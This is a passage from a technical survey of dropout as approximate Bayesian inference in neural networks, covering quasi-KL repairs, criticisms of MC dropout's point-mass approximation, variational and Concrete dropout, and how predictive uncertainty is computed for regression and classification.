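The earlier example of a single weight with $m=1$, $p=0.9$ and $l=1$ shows the cancellation. Subtracting $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e s^2)$ reduces the KL divergence from 1.93 to 1.05 at $s=0.1$ and from 75.61 to 1.04 at $s=10^{-33}$. On a grid with spacing 0.001 the divergence is 7.95, and subtracting $-\log 0.001\approx6.91$ also leaves 1.04.

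The gradient with respect to $m$ is $p\,l^2m$, which is weight decay, so the repair doesn't change dropout training. It also doesn't need the assumptions about wide layers and random centres in Gal's proof.

The harder question is whether a small quasi-KL divergence means that $q$ is a good approximation. Let $S$ be the set of points on which $q$ puts its probability, and let $Z_S$ be the sum of the target's density over those points. Then

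$$\mathrm{QKL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_S]-\log Z_S,$$

where $p_S$ is the target restricted to $S$ and rescaled to sum to one. Minimising this divergence matches the relative probabilities within $S$ and also moves $S$ to places where the target's density is high. Without the last term, $q$ could settle where the target is easy to match but has almost no density.

Hron and colleagues tested the quasi-KL divergence on a case with a known answer. Suppose the target is a Gaussian on a plane, with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and $q$ must be a Gaussian on a line through the target's centre. The quasi-KL divergence is smallest when the line follows the long axis and $q$ has variance 4 along it. In higher dimensions, the solution is principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. This answer is sensible, but it leaves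 no spread in the remaining directions. Dropout also has less freedom than $q$ in this example, because $M$ and $p$ together fix the positions of the points and their probabilities.

If $p=1$, $S$ contains a single point, and the quasi-KL divergence to the posterior is minus the log of the posterior density at that point. Minimising it is then ordinary training with weight decay, which gives no predictive spread. The objective is well defined even in this case, so a well-defined objective is weak evidence that dropout's spread is right.

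### What the repair costs

Unlike the ordinary KL divergence, the quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence $\log p(D)$. The objective can reach $\log\sum_{W\in S}p(D,W)$, which sums the density at a few points instead of integrating it over all weights, as the evidence does.

In the one-weight model, with $y=2$ at $x=1$ and noise variance 1, the evidence is a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance $1+l^{-2}$, evaluated at 2. Its log peaks at −2.11, when $l\approx0.58$, and is −2.92 at $l=100$. The dropout objective at $l=100$ is at least 0.77, its value at $m=0$, which is far above the log evidence it was supposed to bound from below. The objective keeps rising as $l$ grows, because a narrower prior has a higher density at zero. Choosing $l$ by maximising the objective would therefore produce a network that ignores its inputs.

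Gal had encountered this problem with the narrow Gaussians. *Deep Insights* notes that for small enough $s$ the objective favours such a long length-scale that the best weights are zero and the network predicts the average of the data. Gal therefore chose the length-scale by log-likelihood on validation data. Hron and colleagues suggest that the missing bound may explain why dropout users have to do this, whereas users of sparse Gaussian processes can often optimise the bound.

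### Modes that come from the method

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to where $q$ places its points, an objection that would stand even if the divergence were perfectly defined. If the trained weights are $(2,-1)$ and the mask can drop each one separately, $q$ has four points: $(2,-1)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,0)$. The last three are projections of the first onto the axes and the origin, so training can move the first point, but its position determines the other three.

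The posteriors of large networks have many modes, separate peaks that correspond to different ways of fitting the data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes them as distinct basins with high-loss barriers between them. Dropout also has many modes, but they need not match the posterior's, so having them does not by itself make dropout a better approximation than a single Gaussian. If the posterior had peaks at $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, the four points above would cover the first peak and miss the second. If it had only one peak, dropout would still produce four modes.

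The artefact is easy to see in the one-weight model if the observation at $x=1$ is $y=20$ instead of 2. The exact posterior is then a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance ½. Dropout training with $p=0.9$ gives $m=10$, so $q$ puts 90% of its probability at 10 and 10% at 0, which is 14 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. Tuning would push $p$ towards 1, but then $q$ would approach a single point.

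Le Folgoc and colleagues tested dropout on a problem whose exact posterior can be computed. The true curve was a weighted sum of ten smooth bumps at regularly spaced centres, with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the observations had added noise with standard deviation 0.25. The fitted model used the same ten bumps and the true noise level, so it was correctly specified. With a Gaussian prior, its exact posterior is Gaussian. Dropout's distribution over the weights, $q$, puts all its probability on $2^{10}=1{,}024$ points, and none of them equalled the true weights.

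| Approximation | Log density at the true weights | $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\Vert\,q]$ from the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Single best weights | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Dropout | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Gaussian, independent weights | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian, correlated weights | 15.1 | 0.8 |

### How much a probability of zero matters

The infinities in this table are weaker evidence against dropout than they seem. Because the weights are continuous, any single setting of them, including the true one, has probability zero even under the exact posterior. The Gaussians score well because they have a density at the true weights, whereas a distribution on points has none. For the same reason, 1,024 perfect samples from the exact posterior would also score $-\infty$ and $\infty$, even though averaging their predictions would approximate the predictive distribution very well.

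Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, also put all their probability on a few points. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats them as an approximate posterior made of point masses at local peaks. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that an accurate predictive distribution doesn't require a faithful approximation to the posterior, only weight settings from the regions that contribute most to the average. That argument supports point masses in general but not dropout's, because most of dropout's lie wherever the projections happen to fall.

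The useful test is therefore to compare predictions. Once the model adds observation noise, dropout's predictive distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with a positive density everywhere, so the infinities disappear. In the one-weight model with $y=2$, the exact predictive distribution at $x=10$ has mean 10 and standard deviation 7.1. Dropout with $p=0.9$ gives a narrow hump at 10 and a smaller one at 0, with an overall mean of 9 and standard deviation of 3.2. If the true value is 16, the log-likelihood is −3.2 for the exact answer and −19.0 for dropout, which is about as bad as using the single best weight. Dropout does badly here because its two possible weight values are far apart. A large network has many more masks, and the sum of many masked units can vary almost smoothly.

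Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that in networks of rectified linear units with two hidden layers, some setting of the weights under dropout brings the mean and variance of the predictions as close as desired to any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function on a bounded region. This fails with one hidden layer, which affects the spread of predictions between clusters of data. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input, not how predictions at different inputs vary together, and it does not guarantee that dropout training will find such weights. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, saw a nearly constant spread in small regression tests.

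The theorem also assumes that the mask never drops inputs, whereas the original derivation puts dropout before every weight layer, including the first. The difference is easy to work out. Take two inputs that differ in one entry, with mean predictions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. With probability $1-p$ the mask removes that entry, and the network then gives both inputs the same distribution of outputs. A single distribution cannot be centred on both means, so

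$$\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2\ge\frac{1-p}{2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2.$$

If the dropout rate is 0.1 and the means differ by 10, at least one of the two predictions has a standard deviation of 1.6 or more, even if the data determine both values precisely. Applying dropout to the inputs, as the derivation does, therefore rules out some posteriors that a network without input dropout could represent.

### Dropout noise as part of the prior

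The mask can instead be part of the model. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2018) keeps $W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$ but gives $M$ a Gaussian prior and treats $z$ as random before any data arrive. It follows, without approximation, that each column of $W$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and Gaussian otherwise. This is a spike-and-slab prior, which statisticians use to select variables because it expresses a belief that some of them have no effect.

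The usual loss follows in one step. Averaging over the masks, the log posterior density of $M$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\mathbb E_z\left[p(D\mid M,z)\right]-\frac{l^2}{2}\|M\|^2.$$

The log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so this is at least

$$\mathbb E_z\left[\log p(D\mid M,z)\right]-\frac{l^2}{2}\|M\|^2,$$

and maximising the second expression is dropout training with weight decay. The penalty has no factor $p$, because the prior now applies to $M$ whether or not the mask keeps a column. With $l=1$, $N=1000$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the implied noise precision is 5 instead of 4.5.

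This version avoids comparing point masses with a density, since the prior and the approximation for $z$ use the same values, 0 and 1. However, it gives only a single best value for $M$. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe dropout the same way, as a point estimate of the weights combined with masks drawn from their prior, and therefore call it essentially non-Bayesian.

In reply to the criticism that dropout's spread fails to shrink as data accumulate, Nalisnick and colleagues argue that their reading also makes a fixed dropout rate natural, since a prior does not change with the data. But a fixed prior does not imply a fixed posterior. In the one-weight model with $p=0.9$, observing $y=2$ at $x=1$ lowers the exact probability that the weight is switched off from 10% to 5.5%, and observing $y=20$ lowers it to about $6\times10^{-45}$. Dropout at prediction time still switches the weight off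 10% of the time in both cases. Gal reached a similar conclusion in *Deep Insights*, where an approximation built for a spike-and-slab prior drops each column with a probability that depends on the data. Gal saw a search over dropout rates as a partial substitute for this dependence.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried tightening the bound by averaging the likelihood over several masks before taking the log, which gives masks that fit the data better more influence on each training step. Of seven regression datasets, this gave the best test log-likelihood on five, and a variant that weights masks by their rank gave the best RMSE on five. For standard dropout, they used Gal and Ghahramani's published scores instead of rerunning it. On the Energy dataset, the log-likelihood improved from −1.72 to −1.34, but at the dropout rate used there, 0.005, nearly all the masks received equal weight.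 Some of the gain may therefore come from differences in training rather than the tighter bound.

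## What changes when the noise is Gaussian and its size is learned?

Users of ordinary dropout have to choose the keep probability $p$ themselves, usually by training the network several times. Gradient descent cannot adjust $p$ directly, because a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1. Kingma and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which has no such jumps, to make the amount of noise trainable, and called the method variational dropout.

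### One Gaussian per weight

With one random number per unit, Gaussian dropout confines each column of weights to a line, where the KL divergence is undefined. Kingma and colleagues also considered independent noise, with a separate draw for every weight:

$$w=\theta\,\epsilon,\quad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(1,\rho),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q(w)=\mathcal N(w;\theta,\rho\,\theta^2).$$

Here $\theta$ is the trained value of the weight, and $\sqrt\rho$ is the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of that value. A weight of 2 with $\rho=0.25$ has a standard deviation of 1. With independent noise, $q$ spreads over the whole space of weights, so the objection about lines does not apply. Most later work on learned noise uses this version.

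### Sampling outputs instead of weights

To train $q$, we need the gradient of the expected log-likelihood, which we have to estimate by sampling. The simplest method draws one weight matrix for each batch of $B$ examples. If $L_n$ is the log-likelihood of example $n$ under the sampled weights, the estimate for the whole dataset of $N$ examples has variance

$$N^2\left[\frac1B\mathrm{Var}(L_n)+\frac{B-1}{B}\mathrm{Cov}(L_n,L_m)\right].$$

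The variance term shrinks as the batch grows, but the covariance term does not, because every example in the batch shares the same noise draw. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.1, the bracket is 0.101 for a batch of 1,000, compared with 0.001 if the covariance were zero.

Drawing separate weights for each example removes the covariance. It is also very slow, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million random numbers per example. The local reparameterisation trick avoids this cost. The weights affect the loss only through the layer's outputs, and each output is a sum of independent Gaussians. For inputs $h_j$, one output $b$ therefore has the distribution

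$$b\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\delta),\qquad \gamma=\sum_j h_j\theta_j,\qquad \delta=\rho\sum_j h_j^2\theta_j^2,$$

and we can draw it directly as $b=\gamma+\sqrt\delta\,\zeta$ with $\zeta\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$. Different outputs use different weights, so they are independent given the inputs. The layer now needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million.

Sampling the outputs also gives a less noisy gradient than sampling separate weights. Suppose an output sums $J$ inputs, all equal to 1, each weight has mean 0 and its own variance parameter, equal to $s^2$, and the log-likelihood is $-b^2/2$. The expected log-likelihood is $-Js^2/2$, so its derivative with respect to any one weight's variance is $-\tfrac12$. If we sample the weights, the estimate of this derivative is $-\tfrac12\epsilon_i\sum_j\epsilon_j$, where the $\epsilon_j$ are now standard normal, and its variance is $(J+1)/4$.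 If we sample the output, the estimate is $-\tfrac12\zeta^2$, with variance $\tfrac12$. For $J=1000$ the variances are about 250 and 0.5. The noise in one weight has little effect on the output, so it is hard to separate from the noise in the other 999.

The gain in a real network is smaller, because much of the gradient's noise comes from other layers and from the choice of batch. Kingma and colleagues measured the gradient variance on MNIST, with three hidden layers and batches of 1,000:

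| Estimator | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight sample per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| Separate weights per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Sampled outputs | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No dropout noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Sampling outputs roughly halved the variance compared with sampling separate weights for each example, and cut the time per epoch from 1,635 seconds to 7.4. The gains over ordinary dropout need not be as large, because standard dropout code already draws new noise for every example, as an anonymous reviewer of Kingma and colleagues' paper pointed out. Sampling outputs helps other variational methods most, and it partly explains why dropout trains so smoothly.

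### A prior that leaves the weights alone

Plain Gaussian dropout maximises only the expected log-likelihood. For this to be variational inference, the KL term must not depend on $\theta$ when $\rho$ is fixed. A Gaussian prior fails because its KL term contains $-\log|\theta|$. Kingma and colleagues chose a prior that cancels this logarithm:

$$p(w)\propto\frac{1}{|w|},$$

which is uniform on $\log|w|$. It gives a weight the same probability of lying between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10.

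The cancellation takes two steps. Multiplying a random number by $\theta$ stretches its distribution, so the entropy of $w=\theta\epsilon$ is the entropy of $\epsilon$ plus $\log|\theta|$. The average of $\log|w|$ is likewise $\log|\theta|$ plus the average of $\log|\epsilon|$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\tfrac12\log\rho-\mathbb E\left[\log|\epsilon|\right]+\text{const}.$$

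The log-uniform prior is the only one that reproduces Gaussian dropout exactly, because any other prior would make the KL term depend on $\theta$. Kingma and colleagues relate this prior to floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits at any scale. Under this interpretation, the KL term limits how many significant digits each weight can keep. At $\rho=0.0001$, the noise is 1% of the weight, so about two digits are meaningful.

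The reviewer found this prior forced. Many users combine dropout with weight decay, whose penalty depends on $\theta$, but this version of the argument does not account for that penalty.

The average of $\log|\epsilon|$ has no simple formula, so Kingma and colleagues fitted a polynomial:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\log\rho+1.161\rho-1.502\rho^2+0.586\rho^3+\text{const}.$$

The approximation was fitted for $\rho\le1$ and fails badly outside that range. At $\rho=10$ it gives 449, leaving out the constant, whereas the correct value is about 0.6. An optimiser could raise the approximate objective without limit by adding noise.

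Kingma and colleagues did cap $\rho$ at 1, which corresponds to a dropout rate of one half, but their stated reason was that large values of $\rho$ made the gradients so noisy that training got stuck there.

They tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks with learned noise matched or beat ordinary dropout and fixed Gaussian noise on classification error in every condition. The gains were largest in small networks, where the learned noise was much lower. However, the baselines used a dropout rate of 0.5 in the hidden layers for every network size, and the reviewer asked why nobody had lowered it for the small ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. The best results on MNIST came from dividing the KL term by three to prevent underfitting, which meant the objective was no longer a variational bound.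 The tests measured only classification error, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

### Letting the noise grow until weights vanish

When $\rho$ is very large, the noise is much larger than the weight, much as a dropout rate near 1 removes a unit almost every time. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017) removed the cap on $\rho$ and gave each weight its own value, which required two technical changes.

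Molchanov and colleagues reduced the noise in the gradient by writing the weight differently. With $w=\theta(1+\sqrt\rho\,\epsilon)$ and $\epsilon$ standard normal, the derivative of $w$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1+\sqrt\rho\,\epsilon$, which has a standard deviation of 4.5 at $\rho=20$. They instead wrote $w=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ and trained $\sigma$ as a separate variable. This keeps the distribution of $w$ the same but makes the derivative 1.

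The other change is an approximation to the KL term that works for every $\rho$:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\approx0.636\,S(1.873+1.487\log\rho)-\tfrac12\log\left(1+\tfrac1\rho\right)+\text{const},$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid function, $S(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Its error is below 0.009 everywhere. Unlike the polynomial, it levels off as $\rho$ grows.

The one-weight model, with noise variance 1 and a single observation $y$ at $x=1$, shows when this objective removes a weight. For a given $\rho$, the best trained value is $\theta=y/(1+\rho)$, and the expected log-likelihood is then $-\tfrac12y^2\rho/(1+\rho)$ plus a constant. Increasing $\rho$ always lowers this term and raises $-\mathrm{KL}$. If $|y|\le1$, the gain in $-\mathrm{KL}$ exceeds the loss in expected log-likelihood at every $\rho$, so the objective is highest as $\rho\to\infty$. In that limit, $\theta$ and the variance $\rho\theta^2$ both shrink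 to zero like $1/\rho$, so the weight becomes exactly zero, with no noise. With many observations, a weight similarly disappears when its least-squares estimate is within one standard error of zero.

In practice Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero when $\log\rho$ exceeded 3, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 0.95. Networks trained from scratch could lose too many weights before learning anything useful, so they often began with a trained network or introduced the KL term gradually. The results for three networks were:

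| Network | Data | Error before | Error after | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, fully connected | MNIST | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68 times |
| LeNet-5, convolutional | MNIST | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280 times |
| VGG-like, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48 times |

The best competing methods in the paper's comparison reduced the two LeNet networks 56-fold and 200-fold. These figures count only nonzero weights, so the saving in storage or time can be smaller. The paper's own method doubles the time of each training pass.

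Molchanov and colleagues also trained on images with random labels. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels, but the new method removed every weight and made the same prediction for every image. A network that had already memorised the labels could keep them, even though its variational objective was lower than the empty network's.

Later comparisons on larger tasks were less favourable to variational dropout. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared it with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights during training. They ran more than 4,000 experiments on a translation model and on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. On translation, magnitude pruning was better when 80% or more of the weights were removed, and it trained 1.65 times faster. On ImageNet, variational dropout initially matched or beat magnitude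 pruning, and it kept more than 70% accuracy with under 4% of the weights, compared with 76.7% for the full network. But when Gale and colleagues left the first layer out of magnitude pruning, pruned the last layer less and trained for longer, variational dropout was ahead only at the highest levels of sparsity.

Variational dropout also took longer to train than magnitude pruning, at 9.75 hours versus 3.15 hours on 32 accelerators. Its remaining advantage is that it learns how many weights each layer needs, which is useful for compression but gives little evidence about whether $q$ resembles a posterior.

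### Why the log-uniform prior fails

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, showed that under this prior there is usually no posterior to approximate. The proof is short. Suppose the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w=0$, as it is for standard networks. Then there is some interval $(-c,c)$ in which it stays above a positive number $r$. The denominator in Bayes' rule is therefore at least

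$$\int_{-c}^{c}\frac{r}{|w|}\,dw=2r\int_0^c\frac{dw}{w}=\infty.$$

The integral is infinite however narrow the interval, because the prior puts infinite mass next to zero. More data cannot fix this as long as a weight of zero remains possible. The posterior is then improper, meaning it cannot be rescaled to have total probability one. Large weights can also contribute infinite mass, as in a logistic model with one observation of class 1 at $x=1$, where the likelihood approaches 1 as $w$ grows.

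Cutting the prior off at very small and very large values makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. For that logistic model, Hron and colleagues derived the posterior mean exactly. It is about 72 if $|w|$ can range from 0.001 to 1,000, and about 36,000 if $|w|$ can range from 0.000001 to 1,000,000. As the lower cut-off goes to zero and the upper one to infinity, the mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two cut-offs change together.

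Hron and colleagues note that, with shared noise, one could instead put a prior on the shared multipliers alone, which makes the KL divergence well defined. The values $\theta$ are then ordinary parameters with no penalty, and a large network could overfit.

The method still works because the variational objective never uses the infinite mass. Apart from an infinite constant that doesn't affect training, the KL term depends only on $u=\theta^2/(2\sigma^2)=1/(2\rho)$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $D(\sqrt u)/\sqrt u$, where $D$ is the Dawson function, available in standard software. This derivative is positive, so the KL term always favors more noise relative to the weight. In the one-weight model with $y=2$, the objective has a sensible maximum near $\rho=0.65$, where $q$ has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, even though no posterior exists.

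Hron and colleagues therefore interpret variational dropout as penalised maximum likelihood, like the lasso, a regression method that shrinks some coefficients to zero. One term rewards fit and the other rewards noise. On this reading the penalty has no Bayesian meaning, so users can weight it as they like, including dividing it by three. But the spread of $q$ can no longer be interpreted in the usual way, as uncertainty about the weights.

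This reading may also explain why the 2015 experiments did not report sparse networks. When $\theta$ and $\rho$ are the trained variables, the penalty reaches its minimum only as $\rho$ goes to infinity, whereas training $\theta$ and $\sigma$ lets it reach its minimum whenever $\theta=0$. The change that Molchanov and colleagues made to reduce gradient noise therefore also created new minima.

### Repairing the prior

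Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, replaced the log-uniform prior with an ordinary Gaussian for each weight, with mean 0 and variance $v$, and let training choose every $v$. The KL divergence for one weight is

$$\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{v}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\sigma^2+\theta^2}{v}-1\right].$$

The KL divergence is smallest when the prior variance is $v=\theta^2+\sigma^2$, where it equals $\tfrac12\log(1+1/\rho)$. This is constant for fixed $\rho$, so training is again the same as Gaussian dropout with independent noise, but now both the prior and the posterior are proper.

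In the one-weight model with $y=2$, the repaired objective has its maximum at $\rho=\tfrac13$. There $q$ has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so it equals the exact posterior under the learned prior of variance 3. The repaired objective also removes the weight when $|y|\le1$, as the original method does.

The new penalty differs from the approximation of Molchanov and colleagues only by a bounded sigmoid term, and the results were close. On MNIST, the repaired version had an error of 0.76% with a 132-fold reduction in weights, compared with 0.81% and 136-fold for the original. On CIFAR-10, it had 7.75% and 34-fold, compared with 8.08% and 38-fold. The sparsity therefore doesn't depend on the improper prior. However, the repair fits the prior to the same data that trains the network, which can cause overfitting, a risk that Molchanov and colleagues had cited in favour of a fixed prior.

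Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, derived the same penalty differently. They put a uniform distribution on $v$ and approximated its posterior with a single point. They call the result a full Bayesian justification of Gaussian dropout, but this claim is too strong because the finite KL divergence they use for that point is really a quasi-KL divergence, equal to the log of the length of the uniform distribution's interval. Their method still sets each weight's prior variance to the value that fits best.

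### Learning the rate of ordinary dropout

Uncertainty estimates mostly use 0-or-1 masks, and here too the keep probability matters. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made it trainable by replacing each mask entry with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z=S\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),\qquad u\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

The random number $u$ does not depend on $p$, so we can differentiate $\tilde z$ with respect to $p$ for any draw of $u$. The temperature $t$, set to 0.1, controls how closely $\tilde z$ resembles a true mask. At $p=0.9$, about 92% of draws of $\tilde z$ fall within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

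The formula comes from *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016). Its gradients have low variance and are correct for the softened objective but, as the paper notes, they are biased for the original objective with true 0-or-1 masks.

Learning $p$ also requires the entropy term $h(p)$, which ordinary dropout can ignore. Less noise usually improves the fit to the data, so without this term training would tend to switch dropout off. For a layer that applies dropout to $J$ units, the term contributes $-J\,h(p)/N$ to the objective per data point, so it pushes $p$ towards $\tfrac12$ less strongly as the number of data points $N$ increases.

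Suppose the one-weight model sees the same observation, $y=2$ at $x=1$, $N$ times, with a prior length-scale of 1. The best dropout rate then satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2N^2}{N+1},$$

which gives rates of 0.27, 0.065 and 0.011 for one, two and three observations. At three observations $q$ has a variance of 0.02, against 0.25 for the exact posterior. Learning the rate makes the spread shrink with more data, as it should, but in this small model it shrinks far too fast.

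In wide networks, the learned dropout rates fall much more slowly as the training set grows. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from a noisy straight line. The learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 data points and still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers stayed higher and rose with network width.

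The method mostly matched careful tuning by hand and sometimes beat it. Both reached 98.6% accuracy on MNIST. In labelling every pixel of road scenes, the method scored 67.4 on the standard overlap measure, against 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 without dropout. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. In a simulated pendulum task, the rates fell automatically as the controller collected data, and the reward equalled that of a fixed rate. Retuning by hand is impractical there because it would require retraining after every episode.

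On nine small regression datasets, the method had lower RMSE than hand-tuned dropout on five. Its test log-likelihood was higher on only four, even after Gal and colleagues refitted the noise precision $\tau$ in a final step. Before that step it was lower on eight of the nine, so the score depends strongly on $\tau$ as well as on the dropout rate. Gal and colleagues still had to choose the length-scale on validation data, so the method replaces a search over one rate per layer with a search over a single number.

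Engineers now use Concrete Dropout in networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes a model with 25 such layers, each learning its own dropout rate, and 50 random passes per prediction. The method's flexibility is still limited because it learns one rate per layer, not a distribution for each weight, as *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes. Training also does not compare the spread of the predictions across passes with the network's actual errors, so *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on computer-aided engineering, cautions that the spread may need calibration on held-out data before it is read as a prediction interval.

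## How is uncertainty computed from a dropout network, and what did the first tests show?

Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, keeps dropout on during prediction. It doesn't change the trained weights, so it also works on networks trained with dropout for other reasons.

### Regression

For a new input $x^*$, the procedure is:

1. Draw fresh masks with the same keep probability as in training, run the network, and record the output $\hat y_1$.
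2. Repeat until there are $T$ outputs.
3. Take their average as the prediction.
4. Add the variance of the outputs to the noise variance $1/\tau$.

In symbols, the predictive mean and variance are

$$\mu=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\hat y_t,\qquad v=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(\hat y_t-\mu)^2+\frac1\tau.$$

The two parts of $v$ are added because each pass gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat y_t$ and variance $1/\tau$, and the variance of a mixture is the variance of its means plus the average of its variances. The noise precision $\tau$ is either computed from the weight decay or chosen by a search on validation data.

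Suppose five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6. The mean is 2.2 and the average squared deviation from it is 0.08. With $\tau=4.5$, the noise adds $1/\tau \approx 0.22$, so the total variance is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.55. About a quarter of the variance is epistemic.

Gal calls this variance estimate unbiased, but dividing by $T$ underestimates the spread among passes, giving on average $(T-1)/T$ of the true value. In the example, dividing by 4 instead of 5 would give 0.10 instead of 0.08. With 50 passes the difference is negligible.

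The mean and variance are only a summary. The full predictive distribution is a mixture of $T$ Gaussians, and Gal and Ghahramani expect it to have many humps. The log-likelihood uses the whole mixture. For a single output,

$$\log p(y^*\mid x^*,D)\approx\log\sum_{t=1}^T\exp\left(-\frac\tau2(y^*-\hat y_t)^2\right)-\log T-\frac12\log2\pi+\frac12\log\tau.$$

If the true value in the example is 3.0, the mixture scores −1.35. A single prediction of 2.2 with only the noise variance scores −1.61, so accounting for the spread among passes raises the score by about 0.25.

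Computing the first term directly can fail numerically. If a prediction misses by 20, the exponent is −900, and $e^{-900}$ rounds to zero in double precision. If this happens in every pass, the log is minus infinity. The usual remedy, called log-sum-exp, is to subtract the largest exponent before exponentiating and add it back after taking the log. The estimate is also slightly too low on average, because it is the log of a noisy average, but this bias shrinks as $T$ grows.

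The scale of the spread depends on the non-linearity and the prior, so Gal and Ghahramani suggest comparing a test point's standard deviation with those of other data. A value of 5 suggests high uncertainty if most other points have values between 0.2 and 2, and low uncertainty if most lie between 10 and 15. This comparison ranks predictions by uncertainty but doesn't give reliable intervals.

### Classification

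In classification, pass $t$ gives a vector of class probabilities $p_t$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these vectors and let $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$ be the entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Gal describes three ways to summarise the passes:

- **Predictive entropy** is $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the average prediction.
- **Mutual information** is $H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$, the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes.
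- **Variation ratio** is $1-f/T$. Here one draws a label at random from each $p_t$, and $f$ is the number of times the most common label comes up.

The table gives their values for two classes when half of the passes return one vector and half return the other. The variation ratios are the values they would approach over many passes.

| Vectors returned | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio |
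|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

When every pass returns (0.5, 0.5), the passes agree that the outcome is a coin flip, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. When they return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each pass is fairly confident but they contradict each other. The average entropy of a single pass is then 0.33, and the remaining 0.37 is epistemic. Predictive entropy and the variation ratio cannot tell these cases apart because, with many passes, both depend only on $\bar p$. (Gal's thesis gives 0.5 for all three measures in the last row. That is right for the variation ratio, but the other two equal $\log 2\approx0.69$.)

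Many people use the standard deviation of a class probability across passes as the measure of uncertainty. With two classes and small disagreements, the mutual information is roughly the variance of that probability divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so the two measures should rank inputs similarly unless $\bar p$ is close to 0 or 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports similar rankings for a Bayesian neural network and an ensemble, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98.

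Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, argues for mutual information, claiming that variance is high near a probability of 0.5 even when the passes agree. That is true of the variance of the label, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, but the variance of the probability across passes is zero whenever the passes agree.

### Noise that depends on the input

A single $\tau$ assumes that the data are equally noisy everywhere. This is often wrong. A camera image of a featureless wall, for example, gives much less information about distance than one of a textured street. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave the network a second output, the noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$ at each input, and trained both outputs with the loss

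$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2.$$

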